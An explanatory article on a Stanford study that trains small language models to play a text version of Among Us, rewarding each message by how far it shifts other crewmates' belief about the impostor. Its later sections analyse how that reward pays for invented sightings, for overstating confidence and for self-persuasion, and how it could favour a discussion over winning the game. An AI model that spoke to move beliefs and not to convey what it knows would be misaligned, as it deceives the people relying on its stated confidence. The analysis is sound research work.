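# Rewarding language agents in Among Us for shifting other players' beliefs

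## The game as text, and why winning teaches little about talking

Among Us is a multiplayer video game from the studio Innersloth. A crew tries to finish its chores on a spaceship while one or more of its members secretly kill the others. It is a social deduction game, like Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon. In these games, a small group knows things the majority doesn't, above all who is on which side, and the majority has to find out by talking. Players may lie, and for the small group, playing well mostly means lying well.

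Bidipta Sarkar, Warren Xia, C. Karen Liu and Dorsa Sadigh of Stanford University used a text version of Among Us to test whether language models can learn to hold a useful discussion without human conversations to copy. They released their paper, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in February 2025 and presented it that May at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents. Earlier systems had relied on human data. Cicero, a program that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, needed many human games, and reinforcement learning chose its moves without directly controlling its messages. The Stanford group trained the messages directly by rewarding a speaker for how far each message moved the other players' belief about who the killer was. The game's rules help explain why they didn't rely on winning, the more obvious reward.

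### The rules

The standard test game has five players, one impostor and four crewmates, on a 2 by 2 grid of rooms. Each crewmate has four tasks to do. Training also used 1 by 3 and 2 by 3 grids, and three to five tasks. The impostor knows everyone's role from the start, while a crewmate knows only its own. All players act at the same time, and each sees only who else is in its room and who is entering or leaving.

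A crewmate completes a task by staying in the right room for a set time. It receives no observations during that time, so it would miss even a killing beside it. The impostor has no tasks, but an idle player looks exactly like one doing a task, so the impostor can easily pass for a working crewmate. It can kill any crewmate in the same room, subject to a cooldown that restarts after every kill.

Whoever finds the corpse can report it. The report brings all living players to a central room, where they learn who died and who found the body. They then speak in a random order, going through it twice. Each message can have at most 20 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which roughly matches the longest ready-made messages in the original game's "quick chat". Four survivors therefore share eight messages, or at most 160 tokens. Before the first message and after each one, the game also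 polls the living crewmates on whom they would vote for. The poll is used for training and doesn't affect play. After the discussion, the players vote for a living player or abstain. The player with the most votes leaves the game, but if there is a tie or abstaining gets the most votes, everyone stays and play resumes.

The crewmates win, with a reward of +1, when they finish all tasks or vote out the impostor. They lose, with a reward of -1, once impostors equal or outnumber crewmates. With a single impostor, that happens when only one crewmate is left, so the impostor needs three crewmates eliminated, and each crewmate ejected by mistake counts as one of the three.

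Sarkar and colleagues preferred this game to Mafia because nobody can falsify a player's statements in Mafia, whereas Among Us has places and events that players can check claims against. If Yellow claims that Green ran out of room (0,1), anyone who stood in that room can compare the claim with what they saw. *QUACK*, an evaluation framework for social deduction agents, automates this comparison by reconstructing each player's path from the game's logs and checking every claim in the discussion against it. A crewmate in the middle of a game has only its own observations, with a gap for every task it worked on, and no other player can refute a lie about a room that only the liar visited.

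### A language model as a player

The game communicates with players only through text. At each step, a player receives a description of its surroundings and a menu of legal actions. In the paper's example, a crewmate at timestep 56 reads "You are in room (0, 1). You see Player Green leaving to room 2", followed by a note that Task 2 is in the room. The menu is "go north; wait; do task; go south; wait" (the example lists "wait" twice), and the crewmate picks "wait". Each option corresponds to one token, and the software restricts the choice to those tokens, so players cannot make illegal moves. During discussions, players may instead produce any printable token.

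Because the game is represented as text, it is simple to turn a language model into a player. A language model takes a string of text and gives a probability for every possible next token. Here the string is the player's history, meaning everything it has observed, done, said and heard since the game began, and the next token is its action. In reinforcement learning, the rule by which an agent chooses its next action or word is called the policy, written π(a | τ), the probability of action *a* given the history τ. In this experiment the language model is the policy, with no separate planner or notebook.

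The agents use RWKV, a recurrent model, because game histories often run to tens of thousands of tokens per player. Most language models are transformers, which compare each token with all the earlier ones, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. An RWKV model, which Peng, Alcaide and colleagues presented in *RWKV* (2023), carries a summary of fixed size from one token to the next, so each new token takes the same time and memory however long the game has lasted. A poster by Sarkar and colleagues gives the version as RWKV-4. The review *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a model that compresses the past into one fixed state has only a limited capacity to recall a specific earlier token exactly. This is a weakness in a game where the decisive evidence may be one line about Player Green, hundreds of lines back.

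The main experiments used the version with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Peng and colleagues had trained it on 330 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Larger versions were only slightly better at naming the impostor. After Sarkar and colleagues trained each version on this task, accuracy was 0.60 with 169 million parameters, 0.62 with 1.5 billion and 0.65 with 7 billion. One graphics card could train any of their models within 48 hours.

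The model is tiny by 2026 standards. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) calls models of 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters "small". Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, nearly 1,900 times as many as the model here.

### A game with a question in it

The paper models Among Us as a partially observable Markov game, in which several agents act in a world that none of them sees in full. The hidden state includes where everyone is, who is alive, which tasks remain and who the impostor is. Players choose from a set of actions. One rule gives the probabilities for the next state based on the current state and everyone's actions, and a second determines what each player observes. Each player also has a reward, and a discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

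Sarkar and colleagues add to this the question "who is the impostor?", where *Q* is the set of possible answers and *q* is the correct one. *Q* is a subset of the actions, so answering the question is the same act as casting a vote. If Player Green is the impostor, *q* is the action "vote for Player Green".

This matters for training because the software that assigned the roles records the impostor's identity from the first step, so the designers can check any crewmate's belief against it at any point in the game. In the reference games that researchers had long used to study communication, a speaker knows the answer and has to get it across to a listener. In Among Us, no crewmate starts with the answer. One may have seen a player leave a room while another was busy with a task and saw nothing, so each has to take turns speaking and listening.

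### One reward for a whole game

In reinforcement learning, the model plays many games, and the training algorithm makes choices that preceded good results more likely and choices that preceded bad results less likely. In the simplest version of the experiment, the crewmates receive a terminal reward of +1 or -1 at the end of the game and some additional reward for completing tasks. The task rewards arrive earlier, but they carry no information about what anyone said.

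In a hypothetical game, Red is the impostor and kills Purple. Blue finds the body, and Red, Green, Blue and Yellow meet to vote. Green saw Red leave the room where the body was, tells the others, and votes for Red. But Red accuses Green, Blue and Yellow side with Red, and Green is voted out three to one. That leaves Red with two crewmates. Red kills one of them, and the crewmates lose. Green's side gets a reward of -1, even though Green watched well, told the truth and voted correctly.

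If instead Green and Blue vote for Red, Yellow votes for Blue, and Red votes for Yellow, Red is ejected with two of the four votes because the other two are split, and the crewmates get +1. Yellow gets this reward too, despite voting against an innocent player, which could have spoiled the result. Sarkar and colleagues give these two mismatches between vote and outcome as a reason why crewmates trained on winning have trouble identifying the impostor. A third mismatch occurs when the crewmates win by finishing their last task after a discussion that led nowhere, so that eight useless messages precede a reward of +1.

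Credit assignment is the problem of working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the problem in language models, notes that some common methods give every token in an episode the same credit, so one mistake at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct steps after it. PPO, the algorithm used in the Among Us experiment, can distinguish between actions. Alongside the policy, it trains an estimate of how well things are likely to go from each point onward, and it can credit an action with the difference between what followed and what was expected. This is close to temporal-difference learning, an old technique that *TRACE* (2026), a paper on credit for long-running agents, describes as estimating how each step changes the value of the current state. But if the only rewards are for tasks and for the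 final result, PPO has to learn the value of a good discussion from those rewards.

Learning what to say from wins and losses alone is slow. Suppose a well-aimed accusation raises the crewmates' chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, which would be a lot for one sentence. Detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 800 games with the accusation and another 800 without it. Sarkar and colleagues collected games in batches of 30, and free-form discussions hardly ever repeat, so such a clean comparison never arises.

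A message also affects the game less directly than a kill does, because it works only if other players read it as intended, shift their suspicions, and vote accordingly. Zhang lists this dependence of one agent's path on another's actions among the reasons credit is hard to identify, and only 4 of the 56 core methods in the survey are for several agents at once. The other players also change during training. Self-play trained each side in turn against earlier versions of the other, to keep the crewmates from learning tricks that beat only one fixed opponent. As a result, a phrase that helped win games in one round of training may stop helping in the next.

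Later experiments with larger models give some evidence of how poorly the terminal reward teaches social skill. In one set of runs in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used models of 4 to 14 billion parameters and trained a single player among untrained ones, with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Steady improvement was the exception across six games. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and then fell to about 0.38, while in Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler came out best, at about 0.63, which the researchers attribute to its elections and policies, because these leave clearer public evidence of who is on which side. The preprint is unfinished (it marks one curve in a separate experiment as a placeholder), so the exact figures may change.

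One role in Avalon, the Assassin, did improve steadily when rewarded only for wins and losses. The Assassin can rescue a lost game at the very end by guessing which opponent is Merlin, a player with secret knowledge, so its result depends largely on one decision. Rewarding wins taught it to guess better but also to talk less. Zhang and colleagues found that the trained Assassin often just agreed briefly with the others during the missions and saved its real choice for the final guess. A crewmate in Among Us has no such decisive guess, because its vote counts only together with the other players' votes, and it can affect those only by talking.

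## Measuring belief by asking for a vote

A reward at the end of the game can't show which sentence in a discussion helped. To judge individual sentences, Sarkar and colleagues needed to know whom each crewmate suspected at each point in the discussion. They measured this by the probability the crewmate gave to each possible vote.

### The belief survey

The game measures crewmates' beliefs by polling them before the discussion and after each message. Each possible vote is a token that a crewmate's model could produce next, so the software can read the probability of each vote from the model without having it write an answer. The probability of a vote for a player is the crewmate's belief that the player is the imposter. If Blue's model gives "vote for Red" a probability of 0.6, Blue's belief that Red is the imposter is 0.6.

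Probabilities can show changes in belief that are too small to change a vote. If a message raises Blue's probability that Red is the impostor from 0.30 to 0.35, Blue may still vote for Green, and the vote would show no effect. Asking for probabilities also provides more data. After the first killing in the standard game, three crewmates and the impostor exchange eight messages, so the survey runs nine times and collects 27 sets of probabilities from a discussion that ends in four votes.

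The survey excludes the impostor, which already knows the answer and would only show whom it wants voted out. The survey doesn't disturb play, which is harder to achieve with people. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that asking people for their beliefs can change what they do afterwards. In their own tests of language models, they avoided this by asking for beliefs and decisions in separate conversations.

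### The listening loss

Nothing guarantees that these probabilities track the evidence. The untrained model often voted for the wrong players. Sarkar and colleagues therefore trained crewmates with a listening loss, a penalty that depends on the probability a crewmate gives to the true impostor:

L = −log π(*q* | τ)

As before, *q* is the vote for the true impostor and τ is the crewmate's history. The logarithm is natural. A crewmate's loss is 1.61 when it gives the impostor a probability of 0.2, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.11 at 0.9, so moving from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the loss more than moving from 0.5 to 0.9. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, so it is largest when a crewmate is sure of the wrong player. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61.

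Sarkar and colleagues write on their project page that the loss should improve listening "in a calibrated fashion". A crewmate is calibrated if the suspects to whom it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be the impostor seven times in ten. Calibrated probabilities give the lowest average loss. Suppose that Blue's history is the same in 100 games, and that Red is the impostor in 70 of them and Green in 30. Blue can't tell these games apart, so it must give the same answer in all of them. If it gives Red a probability of *r* and Green the rest, its average loss is −0.7 log *r* − 0.3 log(1 − *r*), which is lowest at *r* = 0.7, where it is 0.61. If Blue is too cautious and gives Red 0.5, the average rises to 0.69. If it is overconfident and gives Red 0.9, the average rises to 0.76, because the loss is then 2.30 in each of the 30 games where Green is the impostor.

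Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Researchers have long used such rules to get honest probabilities from people, but they have to assume something about what people want, such as more money. Yamin and colleagues argue that such an assumption is hard to justify for a language model. Training avoids this problem because the algorithm changes the model's parameters to lower the loss, regardless of what the model wants, if anything. The loss is meant to produce calibrated probabilities, but the published results don't establish that it does. They report the share of correct answers, not how often answers given a probability of 0.7 were correct.

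The only outside fact the loss needs is the identity of the impostor, which the game records. It doesn't need human conversations as examples of good arguments or sensible reactions to them. Any stored game can be used for training, however badly the players talked. The listening-only policy, one of the four trained crewmate versions that Sarkar and colleagues compared, learned from games in which the players moved at random and the untrained model wrote all the messages.

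In other versions they added the listening loss to the game reward, which also raised win rates. The weight on this loss strongly affected whether training stayed stable, so they had to choose it carefully. They used 0.1 for game reward plus listening, and 3.0 for the full policy, which was also trained with a reward for speaking.

### What training added, by model size

Sarkar and colleagues trained five sizes of RWKV with the listening loss alone, using the same amount of game data for each, and found that larger models were slightly better at naming the impostor. The table compares the accuracy of the trained and untrained models.

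| Parameters | Untrained | After listening training |
|---|---|---|
| 169 million | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| 430 million | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| 7 billion | 0.22 | 0.65 |

A random pick among four living players would be right a quarter of the time, or a fifth of the time if abstaining were also an option. The untrained models did about that well or worse, so general knowledge of text was almost no help. Training raised accuracy by more than 0.4 at every model size, and the smallest trained model was nearly three times as accurate as the largest untrained one.

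Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because a crewmate may have seen and heard nothing useful. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from listening to other players' messages. The untrained model's messages were mostly unfocused, so the trained models may have learned more from the record of who was in which room than from those messages.

Training weakened the smaller models' general language ability more. Sarkar and colleagues measured this as perplexity on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among. It rose from 27.5 to 45.1 in the smallest model, but only from 6.2 to 7.3 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

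### Belief put into words

Most researchers measure what a language model believes by asking it. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, did this with Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to find hidden wolves. They took 200 finished games between language models and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They gave 40 model configurations the history that a surviving villager had seen and asked them to rate the accuser and the target from -3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf). After showing the message, they asked how far each rating had moved, on the same scale. Since the games were over, the answers couldn't affect play.

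A direct accusation from a villager moved the target's rating 0.98 towards "wolf", and one from a wolf moved it 0.74. But the models saw their own first rating before they reported the shift, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have anchored the second answer. The Among Us survey avoids this problem because the software reads two probabilities separately and subtracts one from the other.

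A model's decisions can also be inconsistent with what it says. In stylised medical diagnosis tasks, Yamin and colleagues found that models' decisions contained information about the patient's true condition that their stated probabilities left out, although the gap was small in the strongest models.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran a broader test that included 500 situations from Werewolf games. They asked each model 16 questions about whether a given player was the werewolf, including how probable this was and, much as in the Among Us survey, whether the model would vote the player out if this were the last round. They treated belief as a single hidden number behind all 16 answers and tested how well that number predicted answers they had held back. It predicted the strongest models' answers well. For the best of them, the stated probability alone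 gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance available from all the other answers together, but it was a much poorer summary in weak models.

The smallest model they tested had 4 billion parameters, while the main Among Us experiments used a model with 1.5 billion. A model that small would probably have been bad at stating its belief as a number, which favours the vote survey. But weak models' decisions were also less consistent with each other, so a small crewmate's vote probability may predict little besides its vote.

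Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes their beliefs harder to measure. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. The crewmates in Among Us answer directly from their history, so one reading is enough. A model that reasons first would need several readings, each after a new chain of thought, or its measured belief would depend partly on which reasoning it happened to write.

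### Votes cast for tactical reasons

A crewmate might not vote for the player it suspects most. Suppose Blue suspects Red most, but nobody else will vote for Red. Blue might then vote for its second suspect, Green, who has a chance of being ejected. Its probability of voting for Green would be high even though it still suspected Red more.

The listening loss discourages such tactics because it scores the probability of the vote only by who the impostor is. But the game reward acts on the same votes. In the example where Red is the impostor in 70 of 100 games, a crewmate whose vote decides the outcome does best to vote for Red every time. The game reward therefore pushes the probability of voting for Red towards 1, while the listening loss holds it near 0.7. In crewmates trained on both, the measured belief is a compromise between estimating who the impostor is and choosing the best vote.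 The conflict is mild as long as crewmates win by voting for the likeliest suspect, but it makes the number less reliable as a probability than the formula suggests. The paper's poster accordingly calls it a "belief" proxy.

### Belief in the philosopher's sense

"Proxy" is a fair word for Sarkar and colleagues to use, because many philosophers think a belief requires more than a number someone can read off. In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) take truth to be the standard for belief. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has a defective belief, though there would be nothing wrong with imagining it. They argue that a model trained only to continue text has a different standard, because its internal states do their job if they predict the text well, even when they are false. Such a model may therefore have no beliefs,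 even if it represents the world. Further training that rewards truthfulness can change the standard and make belief possible.

On this argument, the untrained RWKV model has vote probabilities but perhaps no beliefs. The listening loss brings it closer to having a belief, though only about who the impostor is, because it penalises the model for departing from the truth on that question. Hofweber and colleagues also propose reading a model's strength of belief from its next-token probabilities, as the survey does, but they mean this as a general account.

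Other philosophers, called interpretationists, care less about where a state came from. As Smolin and Wilder explain the view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. One kind of action is weak evidence of belief by that test. A crewmate that believes Red is the impostor should also avoid being alone with Red, but the survey covers only the vote.

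### A witness, a bystander and a follower

The definition works best for a crewmate who saw the murder, because the evidence, suspicion and vote all point to the same player. The crewmate's history contains the killing, so the probability it assigns to the killer should be close to 1 in the first survey, before anyone has spoken. If it isn't, the listening loss is high and training pushes the probability up.

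If a crewmate saw nothing and has no way to tell the three other living players apart, a calibrated guess gives each of them a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10. Anything the crewmate comes to believe after that comes from the other players. Sarkar and colleagues observed that crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims, which sometimes helped the impostor, and that even mentioning a name could draw votes. Yang and colleagues found a similar weakness in the larger models playing Werewolf. When a model already trusted the accuser, its rating of the target rose by 0.94 if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if the accuser was a wolf.

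The listening loss may not correct this. If most accusations in the training games are true, a crewmate lowers its average loss by trusting them, and its probabilities can be well calibrated for those games. But it will be overconfident once it meets impostors who have learned to accuse convincingly.

Belief is hardest to measure in a crewmate who votes with the majority. Suppose Green and Blue both accuse Red, and Yellow's probability for Red rises to 0.8. Yellow may have treated the accusations as two pieces of evidence, or it may just vote for whoever the others name. In both cases the survey result is 0.8 and, if Red is the impostor, the loss is 0.22. To separate the two, an experimenter could give Yellow a clear view of Red in another room at the time of the murder and check whether the accusations still raise Yellow's probability for Red. The difference matters little for training crewmates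 unless the impostor leads the majority.

### Someone has to choose the question

Sarkar and colleagues note that the method depends on the task, because someone must decide in advance which fact about the world the players should try to predict. This limit applies even if the survey measures belief perfectly. In Among Us the choice is easy, because identifying the impostor wins the game and the software records who the impostor is. They think many social deduction games and some real situations have a similar structure, and they suggest that future agents might work out for themselves which facts matter.

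Until then, the survey misses anything useful that doesn't bear on its one question. A crewmate might propose that everyone stay in pairs, or say which rooms still have unfinished tasks. Either message could help the crew win, but the survey shows no change if players' suspicions stay the same.

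## The reward for messages that shift belief

The listening loss teaches a crewmate to follow a discussion, but not what to say in one. Sarkar and colleagues point out that, unlike votes, messages have no correct answer, so they couldn't train speaking the same way. Instead, they rewarded each message based on how it changed the crewmates' beliefs.

### From beliefs to a reward

The speaking reward starts from the sum of the living crewmates' beliefs in the true impostor:

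B = Σₖ πₖ(*q* | τₖ)

Here *k* runs over the living crewmates, with *q* and τ as in the listening loss. Each term is one number from the belief survey. With three living crewmates, B is 0 if nobody suspects the impostor at all and 3 if everyone is certain. The speaker's reward is the change in this sum:

*r* = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

Suppose Red is the impostor and has killed Purple, leaving Green, Blue and Yellow as the living crewmates. In the first survey, they give Red probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.25, so B is 0.95. Green then says it saw Red leave the room where the body was. In the next survey, the probabilities are 0.55, 0.45 and 0.50, so B rises to 1.50 and Green's reward is +0.55. The table continues this invented discussion until each player has spoken once.

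| Message | Green's belief | Blue's belief | Yellow's belief | B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.95 | |
| Green accuses Red | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1.50 | +0.55 |
| Red accuses Green | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.20 | −0.30 |
| Blue accuses Green | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | −0.40 |
| Yellow gives Green an alibi | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1.40 | +0.60 |

Blue's mistaken accusation earns −0.40, even if Blue was sincere and had good grounds for suspecting Green, because the reward depends on who the impostor is and not on what Blue could have known. A lucky guess or an invented sighting earns as much as a real sighting if it moves the others' beliefs equally far. The reward favours good evidence only because accusations based on it are right more often. A mistaken accusation can get an innocent player ejected, as in one of the sample discussions that Sarkar and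 colleagues published on their project page, where a crewmate opened by accusing Player 0 and the group ejected Player 0 by three votes to one.

The listeners' beliefs determine the reward for each message, so the reward is only as good as their judgement. If their probabilities were unrelated to the evidence, the speaker would be learning from noise. Sarkar and colleagues contrast their method with having a language model grade its own output. That requires a model that is already a competent critic, which a model of 1.5 billion parameters is not. In Among Us, the listening loss keeps correcting the listeners' judgements, so a small model can be used to judge the messages.

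### The full crewmate loss

The full policy learns from the game, from listening and from speaking at the same time. Crewmates minimise this loss, averaged over many games:

L = −Σₜ [ γᵗ(*R*ₜ + λ_S *r*ₜ) − λ_L Lₜ − λ_NL log(π / π₀) ]

*R*ₜ is the reward from the game itself. *r*ₜ is the speaking reward, which is zero except when the crewmate has just finished a message. Lₜ is the listening loss, which applies only at surveys. The last term compares the trained model π with the untrained model π₀ and penalises π for moving too far from ordinary language. The weights are 1.0 for speaking (λ_S), 3.0 for listening (λ_L) and 0.05 for staying close to the original model (λ_NL). All the trained versions also have a term for predicting the next observation.

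The paper prints the language term with the opposite sign, which, taken literally, would reward a model for drifting away from English. The paper's text describes a constraint that keeps the model close to English, so the formula above uses the sign that matches that description.

The speaking reward also makes credit assignment easier. It arrives as soon as a message ends, so at most 20 tokens share it, whereas all the moves and words in a game share the terminal reward. Crewmates all win or lose together, but only the speaker receives the speaking reward, so the +0.55 goes only to Green.

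### Next to the reward for winning

With a weight of 1.0, speaking rewards are on the same scale as the +1 for winning. A message that raises three crewmates' beliefs by 0.35 each earns 1.05, slightly more than a win. If the three start with no idea, at one third each, B starts at 1.0 and can rise by 2.0 during the discussion, which equals the difference between winning and losing.

The gap is larger for an ordinary message. An accusation that raises the crew's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent raises the expected terminal reward by only 0.10, from 0 to 0.10. If the same accusation raises B by 0.55, the speaker immediately receives more than five times as much, and luck in the rest of the game doesn't affect that reward. This is why agents can learn to speak from a modest number of games. But it also means that a crewmate learns to choose its words mainly to raise B and only secondarily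 to win.

### Whether the speaker counts as a listener

The paper isn't consistent about whose beliefs count. Its formula sums over all living crewmates, including the speaker, but its introduction describes a reward based on the *other* crewmates' beliefs, and the project page describes an incentive to make other crewmates more confident.

In the worked example, Green's own belief in Red rose from 0.30 to 0.55, which contributed 0.25 of Green's reward of 0.55. Without that contribution, Green would earn 0.30.

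Writing a message can change a language model's own beliefs, because its next probabilities depend on all the text in its history, including what it has just written. An ideal reasoner in Green's position would learn nothing from its own message, since it already knew what it had seen. Sarkar and colleagues observed that merely naming a player draws votes, so a crewmate that writes Red's name may also become more suspicious of Red. The formula as printed can then reward the crewmate for a message that convinced nobody else.

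This does little harm when the accusation is right, because the speaker also has a vote. The listening loss should also shrink the effect, because it trains a crewmate that saw Red leave to suspect Red strongly in the survey before the discussion, so its own message can raise that suspicion only a little. But as long as listening is imperfect, the reward defined this way measures both communication and self-persuasion.

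### An incentive to overstate

The speaking reward adds up probabilities, while the listening loss uses their logarithms, so speakers and listeners have different incentives. A listener does best with calibrated probabilities, but a speaker can earn more reward by sending messages that don't convey them.

Suppose Green has narrowed the suspects to Red and Yellow, and correctly puts the chance that Red is the impostor at 60 per cent. Green is about to speak to Blue, which has no idea which of the two it is. If Green's message leaves Blue with a belief of *x* in Red and 1 − *x* in Yellow, then the belief that Blue is expected to have in the true impostor is

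0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*) = 0.4 + 0.2*x*

This rises until *x* = 1. Blue's expected belief in the truth is 0.52 if Green conveys its actual confidence of 60 per cent, and 0.60 if Green makes Blue certain that it's Red. Green therefore gains by presenting its best guess as a fact, even though Blue will then be completely wrong in four games out of ten.

A reward based on the change in the logarithm of Blue's belief would remove this incentive, because its expected value is highest at *x* = 0.6. But one listener who became sure of the wrong player could then outweigh everything else in the discussion. Adding up plain probabilities keeps each listener's contribution between −1 and +1.

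Some overstatement may help a crew that has to agree on one vote, since hedged messages can split the vote. A listener that learns how often overstated accusations are right can also discount them. The incentive to overstate matters more outside the game, where people usually want to know how sure a speaker is.

### A causal effect, compared with silence

Sarkar and colleagues write that the reward "models the causal effect of each message" on predicting the impostor. This is partly right, because nobody moves, kills or dies between two surveys, and the only important addition to the listeners' histories is the message. The change in B is therefore a fair estimate of the message's effect, compared with the moment before it was sent.

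However, a speaker has to choose between messages. Green's accusation earned 0.55, but a message that also said which room Red came from might have earned 0.90. In that case, the accusation was a poor choice despite its positive reward. The reward can't show this because Green sends only one message at that point in the discussion.

PPO partly corrects for this by comparing each reward with an estimate of the expected reward. If messages in Green's position usually earn 0.70, a reward of 0.55 counts against the accusation. The estimate's accuracy depends on the information it uses. The paper describes independent PPO, in which each agent's estimate uses only that agent's own history. A poster by Sarkar and colleagues names MAPPO, a variant in which the estimate usually uses information from the whole game, which could include what the listeners had seen.

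Researchers on multi-agent learning have a more direct way to isolate one agent's contribution. Kagan Tumer of Oregon State University and his co-authors describe "difference rewards", which compare the whole system's performance with how it would have performed if the agent had acted differently or not at all. The speaking reward resembles a difference reward that always uses silence as the alternative and makes the comparison only up to the next survey.

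Stopping there misses effects that come later. Suppose Green says that the killer must have passed through room (1,0). This means little to anyone until Blue adds that it saw Red there. Green's message earns about zero and Blue's earns the entire rise in belief, although neither would have been enough alone. When two crewmates saw the same murder, the first to speak earns the reward, and the second finds the others already convinced. Because the speaking order is random, this advantage evens out over many games. The first problem doesn't even out, because a message that makes a later one persuasive always earns less than it deserves. The only other source of credit for it is the reward for winning.

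### Why the guarantee of reward shaping doesn't carry over

Adding a reward to help an agent learn is called reward shaping, and it can go wrong. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), include a well-known example in which a simulated bicycle learned to ride in circles. It earned rewards for moving towards its goal and lost nothing by moving away, so it could collect the same reward again on every lap.

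Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that prevents this. The designer gives each state *s* of the world a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which might express how close the agent is to its goal. When the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent receives

F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the same discount factor that the agent applies to its other rewards. Over a game, the discounted extra rewards cancel out. The agent gains γΦ(*s*₁) on arriving in the second state and loses the same amount on leaving it, and so on for every later state. If the potential is zero when the game ends, the total is always −Φ(*s*₀), the potential of the starting state with a minus sign. Nothing the agent does can change this total, so the best policy with the extra reward is also the best policy without it. Ng and colleagues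 also showed that an extra reward of any other form may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extends the result to several agents learning at once. In that setting, the goal is usually a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The paper proves that potential-based rewards leave the set of Nash equilibria unchanged. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single agent, because a game can have many equilibria and the extra reward can affect which one the agents reach.

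The speaking reward resembles potential-based shaping with B as the potential, because the changes in B over a whole discussion add up to its final value minus its initial value. In the table, +0.55, −0.30, −0.40 and +0.60 add up to +0.45, which is the final 1.40 minus the initial 0.95. But the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't apply here, for several reasons.

Most importantly, each speaker is rewarded only for the change in belief that its own message causes. Green earned +0.55 for its accusation and lost nothing when Red and Blue then lowered B by 0.70. If Green repeats the accusation in the second round and raises B again, it earns a second reward for the same belief. Green can't do this alone, because it would be penalized for any fall that its own message caused. But when an impostor is playing, another player is always ready to lower B, and the crewmates together can earn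 more than B ever rises above its starting value. In Devlin and Kudenko's proof, by contrast, a shaped agent receives the extra reward at every change of state, whichever agent caused it.

The crew also keeps what it has earned when the discussion ends, even if B is at 2.5. Potential-based shaping would make the agent give back the final potential by the end of the game. This difference can change which action is best. Suppose Yellow finds a body in a room where it could also finish the crew's last task, and no one can stop it. Finishing the task wins the game for +1. Reporting the body opens a discussion, after which the crew has, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning, for an expected terminal reward of 0.6. Based on the terminal reward alone, Yellow should finish the task. But if it expects its own messages to earn 1.0 in the discussion, reporting is worth 1.6 and becomes the better choice.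 Sarkar and colleagues don't report crewmates behaving like this, but the reward allows it.

Players' beliefs can also fall between discussions without anyone being penalized. If the first vote ejects nobody, thousands of tokens of play may pass before someone finds the next body, and a recurrent model may lose the information that raised its belief. A crewmate can then earn a reward for raising that belief again. This opportunity is limited because each discussion requires a new body and the standard game has room for at most two discussions.

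Two further differences are more technical. The speaking reward omits the factor γ on the later belief, so a rise in belief followed by an equal fall still earns a small net reward after discounting. B also depends on the listeners' own parameters, which change during training, while the original proof assumes that each state has a fixed potential. Devlin and Kudenko's *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* covers changing potentials, so the second difference may matter least.

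The guarantee would hold again if every crewmate received the change in B, correctly discounted, at every step of the game, and the potential were set to zero at the end. But Yellow would then be rewarded whenever Green spoke well and penalized whenever Red lied well. This would make the effect of Yellow's own messages harder to isolate, which was the purpose of the speaking reward. The guarantee also doesn't cover learning speed. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how much potential-based shaping helps depends on the agent's initial estimates and on the size of the task's own rewards. Sarkar and colleagues chose clear individual credit over the guarantee, so only experiments can show whether the reward improves play.

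### Rewarding influence in any direction

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Natasha Jaques and colleagues had already given agents extra reward when their actions changed what another agent did. The researchers calculated the other agent's action probabilities in response to each action the first agent could have taken, then averaged them, giving more weight to the first agent's likelier actions. The extra reward was the difference between this average and the probabilities given the actual action, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

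Unlike the speaking reward, this method compares the message with other possible actions, but it ignores whether the listener's belief becomes more or less accurate. Suppose Red is the impostor and Blue's belief, averaged over everything Green might say, assigns a probability of 0.5 each to Red and Yellow. One message from Green would raise Blue's belief that Red is the impostor to 0.8, and another would lower it to 0.2. The influence reward is 0.19 for either message. If Blue's belief before the message was also 0.5, the speaking reward is +0.3 for the first and −0.3 for the second.

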